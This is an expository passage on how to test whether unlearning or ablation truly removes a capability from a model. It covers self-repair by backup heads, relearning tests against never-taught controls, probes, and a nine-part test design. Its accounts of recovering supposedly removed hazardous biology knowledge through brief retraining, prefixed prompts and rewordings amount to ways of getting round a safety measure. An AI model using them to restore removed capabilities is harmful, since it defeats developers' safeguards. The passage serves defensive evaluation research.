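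Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several model families while the models read ordinary text. They found compensation for many heads in the later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, and the ablated model gave the right token a higher logit than the intact model did. This contradicts the assumption that damage never raises a score.

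Part of this compensation didn't involve any other component taking over. Before producing its logits, a language model divides the running total by a measure of the total's overall size. Ablating a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If L is the original logit of the right token, D is the head's direct effect and k is the old size divided by the new one, then

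change in logit ≈ (k − 1)L − kD.

Suppose L is 15, D is 0.5 and k is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51, a fall of only 0.21, so a 2% change in scale has hidden more than half the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough guide. Rescaling multiplies all the logits by about the same factor, so it can make a loss look smaller on this measure but can't by itself turn a wrong answer into a right one.

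### Backups that look irrelevant

One of the best-studied examples of compensation comes from GPT-2-small, which has 144 attention heads. The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Researchers measure performance by the margin, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Earlier work identified three primary heads that copy the right name to the output and eight backup heads that seem to stand in for them.

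Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured what it costs to ablate each group. The intact model's margin was 2.57.

| Heads ablated | Losses from ablating each head alone, added up | Loss from ablating them together |
|---|---|---|
| Three primary heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating both groups together produces a loss of 1.30, which is 1.9 times the sum of the eleven single-head losses and more than twice the sum of the losses from ablating each group separately. Neither group seems to matter much when ablated alone.

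Gong and colleagues' method looks for heads that become important only after a known set S has gone. Let z₀ be the intact model's logits, z_u the logits with head u ablated, z_S the logits with S ablated, and z_Su the logits with both ablated. The score for head u is

score(u) = size(z_S − z_Su) − size(z₀ − z_u).

The first term is how much ablating u changes the output when S is already missing, and the second is how much it changes the output of the intact model. To get the size of a change v, they calculate

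size(v) = Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²,

where vᵢ is the change in the logit of token i, pᵢ is the probability the intact model gave that token, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. They then average over prompts. If every logit rises by the same amount, the size is zero, because the probabilities stay the same. A backup gets a high score. An irrelevant head gets a score of zero, and so does a head that matters equally with and without S.

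They also prove that the usual measurements of a single component in the intact model can miss a backup altogether. The proof uses a small example. Let q be 1 while the primary heads work and 0 once they are gone, let b be the activity of a backup, and let the right answer's logit be

base + w[q + (1 − q)b].

In the intact model, q is 1, so the formula multiplies b by zero. Neither ablating the backup nor slightly changing b affects the logit. The same holds for an equally active but irrelevant component that isn't in the formula, so any score based only on a component's activity, slope and ablation effect is the same for both. But when q falls to 0, the backup supplies all of w, while the irrelevant component still supplies nothing.

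Real backups aren't hidden so perfectly. In GPT-2-small, ablating all eight backups lowers performance by 0.30 even while the primary heads work. The backups' activity also tends to rise and fall with the primary heads' activity. Ranking heads by this correlation, which requires no ablation, placed a documented backup above another head in 93% of comparisons. The figure was 94% for conditional co-ablation and 67% for the best standard score that measures single heads in the intact model. The proof therefore limits what researchers can learn by measuring components one at a time, but they can still learn about backups from the relations between components.

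As a control, Gong and colleagues chose the 16 sets, out of 5,000 random sets of three heads, that best matched the primary heads in depth, in how much harm ablating them did and in how much it changed the output. With these sets as S, the method ranked documented backups above other heads in about 40% of comparisons, which is worse than chance. The backups were therefore responding to the loss of particular heads and not to damage in general.

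The evidence from other cases is weaker. The method needs S as an input, and its results can be checked against documented backups only for GPT-2-small on this one task. In twelve tests covering four kinds of head, the score's correlation with how much repair each head did averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, ablating the heads the method selected along with the primary set always did more harm than ablating random heads along with it. But one of the methods that use only the intact model did slightly better on average.

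### Brakes and backups

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that some later components constantly counteract a signal, and that ablating the signal's source removes this counteraction too, without the model recruiting a backup.

In an example from Rushing and Nanda, one component adds x to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the first component also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. The 0.7x difference looks like repair, although no component has started adding to the logit to replace what was lost.

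To test their account, Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion weights whether statements were true or false, using pairs that differed in one detail, such as the sport an athlete plays. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers varied the activity of these core neurons along a scale, λ. At λ = 1 a neuron has its normal activity, at λ = −1 it has the activity it would have on the other statement in the pair, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between.

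If a later component switches on only when the signal fails, its contribution should stay flat at first and then rise. If it always opposes the signal in proportion, its contribution should follow a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here E is how much the component contributes to the correct verdict, "own" is its contribution at the halfway point, and γ is a fixed slope. Ahmad and colleagues call a component a counterweight if its slope is negative and a relay if its slope is positive.

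For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, the fitted values on true statements were −0.33 for "own" and −0.73 for γ. In this fit, the neuron lowers the margin for the correct verdict by 1.06 at normal activity and by 0.33 at the halfway point, and raises it by 0.40 when the core neurons signal the opposite verdict.

Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later directions, most of them single neurons, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Sixty-eight had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. The researchers describe all 68 as following the law, but they tested only whether there was a slope, not whether the line was straight.

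They tested the shape by fitting each line to three doses and then predicting the responses at two doses in between. The typical error was 9% of the component's range, but a slightly curved line predicted the same results with about a sixth of the squared error. Beyond λ = −1 the responses levelled off and no longer fitted the line. Each result was also an average over hundreds of statements, so it could change gradually even if a backup switched on at a different dose for each statement. The main results come from one kind of question, with the verdict read from a single token.

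Even if the law is only approximate, the dose scale shows that setting a neuron to zero may do more than switch off its signal. Suppose a neuron's activity is 4 on a true statement and 1 on the false version. The halfway point, 2.5, corresponds to λ = 0, and zero activity corresponds to λ = −1.67. Setting this neuron to zero therefore pushes the model towards the wrong verdict more strongly than swapping in its activity from the false statement, which corresponds to λ = −1.

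Ahmad and colleagues also tried the name task in GPT-2-small. Seven of the ten later heads they could test followed the law. All seven were counterweights, including several that earlier work had labelled backups. Gong and colleagues' own results also show a gradual response. As they turned the primary heads down in four equal steps, the average loss from ablating a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104.

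The two studies report different results for head 6 in layer 10, but both could be correct because their methods differed. Gong and colleagues use this head as their main example of a backup, because its direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.07 to 0.21 after they ablated the primary heads. Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable slope for it. Gong and colleagues set three heads to zero and measured direct effects, while Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal in only two heads and measured total effects.

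A later component's gradual response doesn't show whether it is a brake or a backup. In an invented example, an early component has a direct effect of 1.0 on the right answer's logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.3 in either case.

| Components ablated | Logit if the later one is a brake | Logit if the later one is a backup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| The early one | 0 | 0.7 |
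| The later one | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Both kinds of component can follow Ahmad and colleagues' law exactly, with a slope of −0.7. For the brake, "own" is 0, so the brake subtracts 0.7 at normal activity and contributes nothing at the halfway point. For the backup, "own" is 0.7, so the backup contributes nothing at normal activity and 0.7 at the halfway point. Ablating only the early component therefore removes the ability if the later component is a brake, but leaves most of it if the later component is a backup. A team trying to remove the ability can tell the two cases apart by also ablating the later component and checking whether the logit falls further.

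By this test, GPT-2-small has backups for the name task, because ablating them along with the primary heads hurt performance far more than ablating the primary heads alone. It also seems to have brakes. After Gong and colleagues ablated the primary heads, the combined direct contribution of the eight backups rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rose by 1.16, from −0.77 to 0.39. So about half of the compensation came from heads that, taken together, had been working against the right answer.

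### Needed parts that look unneeded

In arguing for separate localization, Teuber treats success after a lesion as evidence that the ability doesn't depend on the damaged site. Compensation undermines that inference. Suppose a team ablates one group of heads and the biology score falls from 72 to 70, then ablates a different group in a fresh copy and again gets 70. The team might conclude that the model needs neither group for biology. But if ablating both groups lowers the score to 35, then in the earlier tests each group had compensated for the loss of the other.

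Compensation can distort a double dissociation in the same way. If an intervention aimed at history leaves the biology score at 71, it may still have destroyed heads that the model normally uses for biology. The result shows that the model can pass the biology exam without those heads, but not that the intact model answers biology questions without them.

Compensation can also distort a search for components to ablate if the search ranks them by their individual effects. The better a component's backup, the lower the component ranks, and the backup may rank lower still. A team that ablates only the highest-ranked components may therefore leave others that can still produce the target capability. The team can reduce this risk by measuring the remaining components again after each ablation, since a backup is easier to detect once the components it compensates for have been removed.

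Researchers can find out what a part does in the intact model by ablating it while holding later components at their normal output, so that they can't compensate. Gong and colleagues ablated the primary heads while holding the eight documented backups fixed, and the margin fell by a further 0.57. This kind of test suits a claim about which parts a capability normally uses. It would be misleading for a claim of removal, because the later components will still compensate when someone uses the altered model.

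Self-repair happens within a single pass through the model and, unlike recovery through retraining, requires no learning. An ordinary exam score therefore already includes its effects. If the model scores low on a biology exam after an ablation, any self-repair triggered by those questions was not enough to prevent the low score, though other questions might trigger more.

### Controls that have lost their reserve

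Compensation can also make a control capability look untouched. Suppose the name task in GPT-2-small were the control, and a team ablated the three primary heads while trying to remove something else. The model would keep 89% of its margin (2.29 of 2.57), and the team might report that the control had survived.

But the model would now depend much more on its backups. Ablating the eight backups causes a loss of 0.30 in the intact model. Once the primary heads are gone, it causes a further loss of 1.02 (1.30 − 0.28), more than three times as much. The first ablation used up most of the task's reserve, which the margin of 2.29 did not show.

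Plaut and colleagues describe a similar possibility in human readers. Someone with a strong direct route could lose the route through meaning and still read every irregular word correctly. If the direct route were then partly damaged, that person would make errors on irregular words that the route through meaning could have prevented.

For a language model, the second injury might be routine pruning or quantization, which developers often do. An edited model could pass the history exam at full precision but fail it after compression that would hardly have affected the original.

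To check for a hidden loss of reserve, the team can apply the same mild damage to the original model and the edited one. In the earlier example, disabling a random 10% of neurons lowered the original model's history score from 70 to 66. Suppose the edited model starts at 69, and disabling the same neurons lowers its score to 52. The edit lowered the score by only one point, but the same damage now lowers it by 17 points instead of four.

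The team should repeat this with several random sets of neurons, because one set might include the parts that the history capability now relies on. It should also try the kinds of damage the model is likely to meet in use, such as quantization, since a model can tolerate one kind of damage well and another poorly. If a model with a matched control lesion loses just as much history performance under the same extra damage, the edit has weakened the history capability no more than general damage would. The capability is still less robust than before, so it would be wrong to claim that the edit left it intact.

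## Is the capability gone, or only out of reach?

Much of the target knowledge seems to remain in a model after several common unlearning methods. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the tests that recover the knowledge can also teach it to the model. Researchers can distinguish recovery from new learning by giving the same test to a model that never had the knowledge.

### Storage and access

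A patient who can't say what an ostrich is may have lost the knowledge, or may still have it but be unable to retrieve it. Neuropsychologists call the first a storage deficit and the second an access deficit. *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition* links the two to different kinds of brain damage. Knowledge of meanings is permanently lost if disease destroys the neurons that hold it, but if an injury damages the systems that control retrieval, the knowledge is still there and the patient can't always use it.

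From 1979 on, Warrington, Shallice and others proposed signs for telling the two deficits apart.

| Test | Storage deficit | Access deficit |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the same items again | Fails the same items | Fails different items |
| Give a cue or a related word first | Little help | Helps |
| Compare rare and common words | Much worse on rare words | Little difference |
| Leave more time between questions | Little help | Helps |

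In *Category Specific Semantic Impairments* (1984), Warrington and Shallice applied the first test to JBR, a student recovering from a brain infection. They showed him 40 drawings twice in one day, and he identified 68% each time. Their measure of agreement between the two sessions was 0.61, where the maximum is 0.71. This implies that he identified about 25 drawings both times, 11 neither time and four only once. If his successes had been random, he would have identified about 18 only once. Warrington and Shallice calculated agreement only when both scores were between 20% and 80%, because when scores are near zero or 100%, the two sessions agree on most drawings whatever the cause.

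JBR's failures were much less consistent between drawings and spoken words. When he heard the names of the same 40 things, he could explain 78% of them, and the agreement with his answers to the drawings was only 0.26. By the same arithmetic, he could explain about eight of the 13 things he had failed to identify from drawings. Warrington and Shallice concluded that the brain stores visual and verbal knowledge separately. Whether or not they were right, someone who tested him only with drawings would have overestimated what he had lost.

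Caramazza and his colleague Brenda Rapp objected that such signs mean little without a theory of how the mind stores and retrieves knowledge. For example, an injury might permanently cut off access to one item, so that the patient fails it every time, as if the knowledge were gone. Partial damage to a stored item might instead let the patient recognise it on some days and not on others. Hagoort (1997) was also surprised that research on these impairments had paid so little attention to how a healthy mind represents meaning.

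Later studies support the objection. In *Varieties of semantic 'access' deficit in Wernicke's aphasia and semantic aphasia*, Thompson, Robson and colleagues (2015) compared two groups of stroke patients who have trouble accessing meaning. Repeating related items made performance worse only in patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, so "access deficit" covers more than one problem. They also note that patients with semantic aphasia perform highly consistently across words and pictures, and become inconsistent only when one task demands more cognitive control than the other.

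A patient can lose some knowledge and also have trouble accessing what remains. *Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory* reports on three patients who repeatedly failed the same items in different tasks, which suggests lost knowledge. But when they saw photographs for 20 milliseconds instead of 300, they named far fewer of the things they still knew.

### Rewordings, repeated sampling and cues

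Consistency is the most useful of these signs for language models, but a model that always chooses the most probable next word will give the same answer whenever it gets the same question. To test consistency, researchers have to reword the question or let the model choose its words with some randomness.

Suppose an unlearned model gives 40 of 100 target facts when asked in one wording and 40 when asked in another. If they are the same 40, the other 60 may be gone. If the two sets are unrelated, the two wordings together will produce about 64 of the facts, and a third wording would bring the total to about 78. In an extreme case, Peleg and colleagues' RMU model seemed to have forgotten the shuttle disaster until they varied the questions.

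Repeated sampling can reveal knowledge that a single answer hides. If a model gives the right answer with probability *p* each time, the chance that it does so at least once in *k* independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a 5% probability of giving the right answer, that answer will almost never be its most probable one, but there is a 92% chance that it will appear at least once in 50 answers. The measure leak@k applies this idea to unlearning by scoring how much a model reveals over *k* answers.

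Luck also produces right answers if there are enough tries. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question has a 94% chance of choosing the right option at least once in ten tries. Repeated sampling is therefore more informative when the model has to write the answer itself. Even then, researchers need to know how often a model without the knowledge would succeed. If its chance is 0.1% per try, it has about a 5% chance in 50 tries, which is far below 92%. (Someone who wanted to use the knowledge would still have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.)

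Cues need the same comparison. *The semantic storage loss score* describes a test in which patients try to name 64 pictures. When they fail, they hear the first two sounds of the word, such as "os" for "ostrich". If the cue doesn't help and the patient also can't match the word to its picture, the knowledge is probably gone. A hint can similarly help a language model retrieve a fact, but it can also make the fact easier to guess. The options in a multiple-choice question are a strong cue.

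The other two signs don't carry over well to models. Rare facts tend to be easily lost under any general damage to a model, whereas an unlearning method targets whatever is in its forget set, common or rare. A pause between questions changes nothing for a model, because it does no computing during the pause. The closest equivalent may be letting the model write out its reasoning before it answers, but then it might work out a fact it hadn't stored.

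A model can sometimes infer a fact it no longer stores from related facts. For example, a model that has lost a woman's birthplace can still infer it if it retains the facts that she was born in the same house as her brother and that he was born in Lyon. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that facts researchers presume forgotten may persist in this way. They used language models to judge whether an unlearned model's remaining knowledge was enough to infer the target fact, and found that current evaluations tend to overestimate how well unlearning works.

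### Savings

Psychologists have long used relearning to detect memories that a person can't recall. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and later measured how long it took him to learn them again. He expressed the result as savings:

savings = 1 − (effort to relearn / effort to learn the first time).

If a list takes 1,000 seconds to learn and 660 seconds to relearn a day later, the savings are 34%. The person may recall almost nothing at the start of the second session, but something from the first session must have survived, because relearning took less time.

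One weakness in this reasoning is that people get better at memorising lists. It is fairer to compare the time someone takes to relearn an old list with the time they now need to learn a new list of the same kind. Relearning alone isn't evidence that a memory survived. Lashley's rats relearned the brightness habit with practice after their operations, but rats that had never had the habit could learn it too.

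In a relearning test, researchers briefly retrain the altered model, then measure how much of the target capability returns and how quickly. If the capability returns faster than the retraining could have taught it, the alteration had not removed it.

### Five examples

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Łucki and colleagues, who used RMU to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a model.

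| | Accuracy on hazardous biology |
|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4% |
| After unlearning | 29.9% |
| After retraining on five retain-set examples | 62.4% |

The unlearned model scored a little above the 25% expected from guessing. Retraining it on just five examples restored 94% of the lost accuracy, or about 410 more correct answers on a 1,273-question exam. The examples came from material the model was supposed to keep rather than forget.

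Five examples could hardly contain the answers to 410 other questions. More likely, RMU had disrupted the model's use of its knowledge, and a little training on ordinary text undid the disruption. Feng and colleagues treat this result as evidence of fairly weak unlearning, but they think relearning tests in general can't support such conclusions without further checks.

### Tests that teach

A relearning test on the retain set assumes that training on the retain set can't teach a model anything about the forget set. Feng and colleagues tested this with TOFU, the set of questions about invented authors. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each of 200 authors. They then trained Phi-1.5, a model released before these authors were invented, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions.

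The training significantly raised Phi-1.5's accuracy on questions about authors it hadn't been trained on. The model couldn't have remembered these authors, and facts about one invented person shouldn't reveal facts about another. Feng and colleagues conclude that the questions share accidental patterns that a model can learn. For instance, the right option might tend to be the longest, or an author's name might be a clue to their place of birth.

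If Phi-1.5 had been an unlearned model, researchers would have concluded from its higher score after training on the retain set that it had kept the facts it was meant to forget. This is a serious problem for any relearning test that trains a model on questions like those in the exam. The objection is weaker for the biology result, because the biology model had only five examples to learn from, while Phi-1.5 had at least 100 questions. Even so, a model can learn an exam's patterns quickly, and without a control nobody can tell how many of the 32.5 recovered points came from that.

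Prompts can also add information. In the same work by Łucki and colleagues, a fixed text of 100 tokens placed before each question raised accuracy on the biology exam to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues calculate that such a text can carry about

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits,

since the model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens. Specifying the right option for 55% of some 1,300 four-option questions takes about

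1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits.

So the text has room for the answers, especially since guessing gets a quarter of the questions right, but it doesn't necessarily contain them. Feng and colleagues also prepared a text with the help of a model that had memorised the exam, and placed it before the questions for an ordinary model. The ordinary model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. That model had not undergone unlearning, so the text can't have worked by reversing it. The text might have supplied information about the answers or helped the model use knowledge it already had.

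Measured accuracy also depends heavily on the answer format. Researchers can score a multiple-choice question by the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, or leave out the letters and compare the probabilities of the answer texts. When Feng and colleagues retrained unlearned models, accuracy recovered under letter scoring but not under answer-text scoring, especially for models treated with NPO. With text added before the questions, an unlearned model scored 53.9% by letter but only 26.3% when it had to write the answers.

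Feng and colleagues take this as a reason not to conclude that the information is in the model. They are right if the letter score reflects exam habits. But knowledge can be available in one format but not another, as JBR's was. If a control shows that the letter score didn't come from teaching or the prompt, success in that one format refutes the claim that the knowledge is gone. To interpret the low score for written answers, researchers also need the original model's score in the same format, since writing an answer is harder than choosing one.

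They also measured how easily short added texts could get models to write the correct answers. This was harder with the RMU model than with the original, but tended to be easier with NPO. The NPO result is difficult to explain as surviving knowledge, because unlearning is very unlikely to have added knowledge of hazardous biology. The measure must therefore partly depend on something else, such as how readily a model's output changes.

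Retraining a damaged system also changes what remains of it. In *Exploring the impact of plasticity-related recovery after brain damage*, Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged a network that read single words, then retrained it to see whether recovery could help explain the dissociations seen in patients. For an AI model, it is therefore safer to measure selectivity first and run the relearning test on a separate copy.

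### A model that never learned the target

The control that answers Feng and colleagues' criticism is to apply the same retraining to a model that never learned the target. Let U₀ and U₁ be the unlearned model's scores before and after retraining, and N₀ and N₁ the scores of the never-taught model. Whatever the retraining teaches should raise both models' scores, so an estimate of how much came from surviving knowledge is

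(U₁ − U₀) − (N₁ − N₀).

In an invented example, retraining raises the unlearned model's biology score by 35 points.

| | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model | 31 | 66 | 35 |
| Never-taught model, first possibility | 30 | 34 | 4 |
| Never-taught model, second possibility | 30 | 61 | 31 |

In the first case, about 31 of the 35 points come from knowledge that survived. In the second, only about four do, and those could easily be noise. Someone who tested only the unlearned model would get the same result in both cases.

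The two models need the same retraining data, settings and question format, and should be equally good at everything except the target. A comparison model with no knowledge of biology or chemistry would learn about toxins slowly, which would make the unlearned model's recovery look misleadingly fast.

This may have happened with the models that Shilov and colleagues retrained on biology. The RMU model relearned it seven times as fast as the strictly filtered model, a saving of 86%. But the strict filter had also removed the adjacent fields, so some of that saving may be due to the filtered model's lack of related knowledge.

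For large language models, it is hard to get a version that was never taught the capability. Retraining is expensive, and Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that outside auditors have no access to proprietary training data. Some methods make retraining cheaper by splitting the data into parts and saving copies of the model during training, so that a developer can restart from a copy that hasn't yet seen the target data. These methods have to be planned before training, so they can't help with a model that was already trained without them.

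Invented facts make it easier to create a control. Researchers can take two copies of one model, train the first on some invented facts, and then apply an unlearning method to remove them. The second copy is never trained on those facts, so it serves as an almost exact control when both copies get the same relearning test. However, facts from a brief final round of training may be easier to remove than facts that appeared thousands of times in the original training, so a method that passes this test might still fail to remove real biology knowledge.

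Slow relearning doesn't prove that knowledge is gone. Feng and colleagues mention methods that train a model to resist later retraining. Such a model might relearn biology slowly even if it still had all its biology knowledge. Researchers can check for this by teaching both models something new and unrelated to biology. If the unlearned model is slow at that too, its slow relearning of biology is only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

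### What remains in the hidden layers

Researchers can also look for surviving knowledge inside a model. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) did this with image classifiers in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*. These classifiers turn an image into a list of features, and a final layer uses the features to pick a class, such as "airplane". After making a classifier unlearn one class, they froze its features and trained a new final layer, called a linear probe, on images of every class. If the probe recognises the forgotten class, the features still contain enough information to distinguish it.

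The crucial control was a network trained from the start without the forgotten class. Neither it nor the unlearned networks below ever named that class, but the probes were much more accurate on it. The table gives the probes' accuracy on the forgotten class in two image collections, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes).

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 94.0% | 75.0% |
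| Never taught the class | 77.4% | 85.2% |
| Unlearned with random labels | 92.5% | 79.0% |
| Unlearned with NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 67.2% |

On CIFAR-10, a probe identified the unlearned class with 92.5% accuracy after unlearning with random labels, and with 77.4% accuracy in a control network that had never been taught the class. Features learned from other classes also help to identify a new one, as wheels and wings might for an airplane. So only about 15 points are evidence of surviving knowledge, though without the control the 92.5% would suggest that unlearning had removed almost nothing. On CIFAR-100 there is no such evidence, because the probe did better in the control than in the unlearned network. Gao and colleagues also tested a larger image collection and the removal of several classes at once, and in all of those tests the probe did better in the random-label network than in the control.

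NegGrad+ left less readable information about the forgotten class than the never-taught network had. If the aim is to match a model that never saw the data, this is more removal than necessary. It may also have lowered the network's own accuracy on the other CIFAR-10 classes, which was 92.9%, compared with 94.7% for the never-taught network.

A simpler experiment provides the strongest evidence that forgetting can be superficial. Gao and colleagues applied the random-label method to the final layer alone, which left every feature of the original network unchanged. Accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class still fell to zero, and accuracy on the others was 93.4%, slightly better than when the method could change the whole network. Accuracy on the forgotten and retained classes therefore can't distinguish a network that has lost its knowledge from one that only has a different final layer.

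But a model can contain readable information without having the capability to use it. The never-taught network contained enough information to identify most airplanes, but it couldn't label anything an airplane until someone trained a new layer with labelled examples. As Quirke's work on attention heads illustrated, a probe's success also doesn't show that the model relies on the information the probe reads, since later parts of the model may not use it.

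The gap between having information and being able to use it may be wider in language models, which write their answers over many steps. A probe may be able to pick the right option in a biology question from a model's internal activity even if the model can't explain the answer or carry out a procedure that depends on it. If a probe can read more of this information from the model than from one that was never taught it, that is evidence against the claim that the knowledge is gone, but not against the claim that the model can't currently perform the task. A relearning test with the never-taught model as a control shows how much training it would take to restore the capability from the leftover information.

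## What should a test of selective removal contain?

A test of selective removal should rule out each of the other reasons a model might do badly on the target and well on everything else. The table lists the test's nine parts, roughly in the order a team would carry them out.

| Part of the test | Explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Target, controls and pass marks fixed beforehand | The team drew the target around whatever the model lost |
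| Several formats for the target test | The model lost only one way of answering |
| Controls from near to far | The damage spread to neighbours nobody tested |
| A ladder of doses | The pattern appears only at one convenient strength |
| A matched control lesion | Any damage this severe would have done the same |
| A second intervention, aimed at a control | The control test couldn't have detected a loss |
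| Co-ablation of backups | Spare parts still support the target |
| Relearning against a never-taught model | The capability is still there but out of reach |
| Fresh questions and seeds | The team picked a lucky result |

### Checks before the intervention

The team starts by writing down what the model should no longer be able to do, what it should still be able to do, and how large a loss on each control would matter. This is easier when the target is a set of software tools than when it is virology, whose border with immunology is much less clear. Anyone can list the tools in advance, which leaves little room to argue later about whether a lost tool belonged to the target. Xu and colleagues describe ToolDelete, a method that removes a model's learned ability to use particular tools. Deleting 20% of one model's tools lowered its score on those tools from 75.7 to 28.7, while its score on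 the other tools went from 73.1 to 73.3.

The data, scoring and training code behind a test also need checking. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, checked all three before looking at any unlearning results in their audit of 234 unlearned models that answer questions about images. One question set had 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, because it repeated each question with the options in different orders. A random split would have put copies of about half the forget questions into the retain set, so the model would have kept training on questions it was supposed to forget.

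One lenient scoring rule accepted any answer containing the right letter. When the prompt left out the options, an untrained model scored 87% under this rule, and it still scored 84% when a wrong letter was marked as correct. A control test scored this way can hardly distinguish a model that knows the answers from one that doesn't, so it would show "sparing" after almost any intervention.

Ablation code can also fail without any visible sign. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared two pieces of code that were both meant to disable one attention head at a time, but did so at different points in the layer. The effects they measured for the same heads were nearly uncorrelated (0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The faulty version came from existing code that nobody had audited.

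Khan and colleagues also give evidence for testing in several formats. They trained one model on questions with the options in varying orders, so that it would learn the content and not just the letter. They then used six methods at three strengths to make it forget some of the questions. On one question set, ScienceQA, the unlearned models got some of the forgotten questions wrong in the original order but answered 25% of these correctly in every other order. For a reference model that had never trained on the forgotten questions, the figure was 6%. On the other question set the figures were 9% and 7%, so the problem doesn't always arise. A sensible minimum is for the target capability to fail in three formats: a multiple-choice test with reordered options, a test with written answers, and a task that requires using the knowledge.

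### Doses and matched damage

Khan and colleagues used the learning rate as a dose. At the lowest of three rates, most methods barely changed the model. At the highest, five of the six lowered the target score far below the reference model's and also ruined performance on the retained questions. The ranking at the highest rate tended to be the reverse of the ranking at the lowest, so a comparison at a single rate could have put almost any method first, depending on the rate chosen.

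Two interventions that have different effects at a low dose can also look alike at a high one. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) disabled growing shares of two models, using lesions aimed at two types of aphasia and random lesions of the same size. In an ordinary model, the curves for the two aimed lesions soon converged at a similarly low score. In a mixture-of-experts model, they moved apart, and the gap widened when the lesions reached about 2%.

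A control lesion that disables the same number of parts as the targeted lesion can still be far too gentle or far too severe, so matching the number isn't enough. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* reports that zeroing one type of attention weight in the first 13 layers of a small model cut the average length of its answers from 27.4 to 2.9, while zeroing the same number of random weights left it at 27.3. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), the random lesion did more damage. Removing 18 layers of one type from a small Qwen model raised its perplexity to about 268,000, and removing 18 random layers raised it to about 1.7 million.

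The team should instead adjust the random lesion until it does as much general harm as the targeted one. *Reading Without a Reader* measured severity by the shift in next-word predictions. The same measure, taken on ordinary text, would work here because it favours neither of the abilities being compared.

The number of random lesions limits how strong the result can be. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) compared the set of neurons for each of 16 constructs with 320 random sets. If a targeted set does more harm than all 320, the probability of that happening by luck is 1 in 321, or 0.3115%. To keep the overall error rate for 16 comparisons at 5%, the smallest probability must be below 0.05/16, or 0.3125%, so 320 random sets are just enough. At the end of the model's training, eight of the 16 passed. With only 20 random sets, the lowest possible probability would have been 1 in 21, or about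 4.8%, so none could have passed.

A few of the random sets included especially important neurons, and the spread of results kept growing as the researchers drew more sets. When this happens, reporting the targeted lesion's rank among the random ones is safer than counting standard deviations, which assumes a stable spread.

### A worked example

In this invented example, test A covers virology and test B covers Roman history, each with 400 four-option questions. The team has removed virology from one copy of a model and Roman history from another. It has also randomly damaged a third copy, enough to disturb the model's predictions of ordinary text as much as removing virology did.

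| Copy of the model | Test A (virology) | Test B (Roman history) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 80 | 80 |
| Virology removed | 35 | 76 |
| Roman history removed | 77 | 38 |
| Matched random damage | 66 | 64 |

The copy without Roman history is 42 points better at virology than the copy without virology, and 38 points worse at history. Damage to one shared resource can't produce this crossover as long as damage never raises a score.

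The randomly damaged copy adds another crossover. It scores 31 points higher in virology than the copy without virology and 12 points lower in history. With 400 questions, a 12-point difference is nearly four standard errors. The two exams are also about equally sensitive to damage, since random damage lowered scores by 14 points on one and 16 on the other.

It is still too strong to say that virology was removed. Guessing would give 25%, so the model has kept 10 of its original 55 points above chance. Those 10 points may come from leftover virology or from answers the model can infer from other knowledge. Only a comparison with a model that was never taught virology can settle this. In Khan and colleagues' audit, reference models that had never trained on the forgotten questions still got 77% to 85% of them right. If a model that was never taught virology also scored 35% on the virology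 exam, this exam could not detect any remaining virology knowledge.

The team can say that the intervention removed most of the virology that test A measures and harmed Roman history less than equally severe random damage did. Calling Roman history "spared" would be too strong. Its score fell by only four points, but with 400 questions per score the true loss could be almost nine, so the result would fail an equivalence test with a five-point margin.

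Suppose the team also gives an immunology exam, on which the intact model scores 80 and the copy without virology scores 52. The copy has lost about half of the intact model's advantage over guessing. If matched random damage lowers the score only to 65, fragility alone doesn't explain the drop.

The two-by-two table still shows the crossover between virology and Roman history as clearly as before, so a team that published only that table would have a convincing case for a claim that is too broad. The claim should now be that the intervention removed most of the virology and about half of the immunology that these exams measure, while harming Roman history less than equally severe random damage did.

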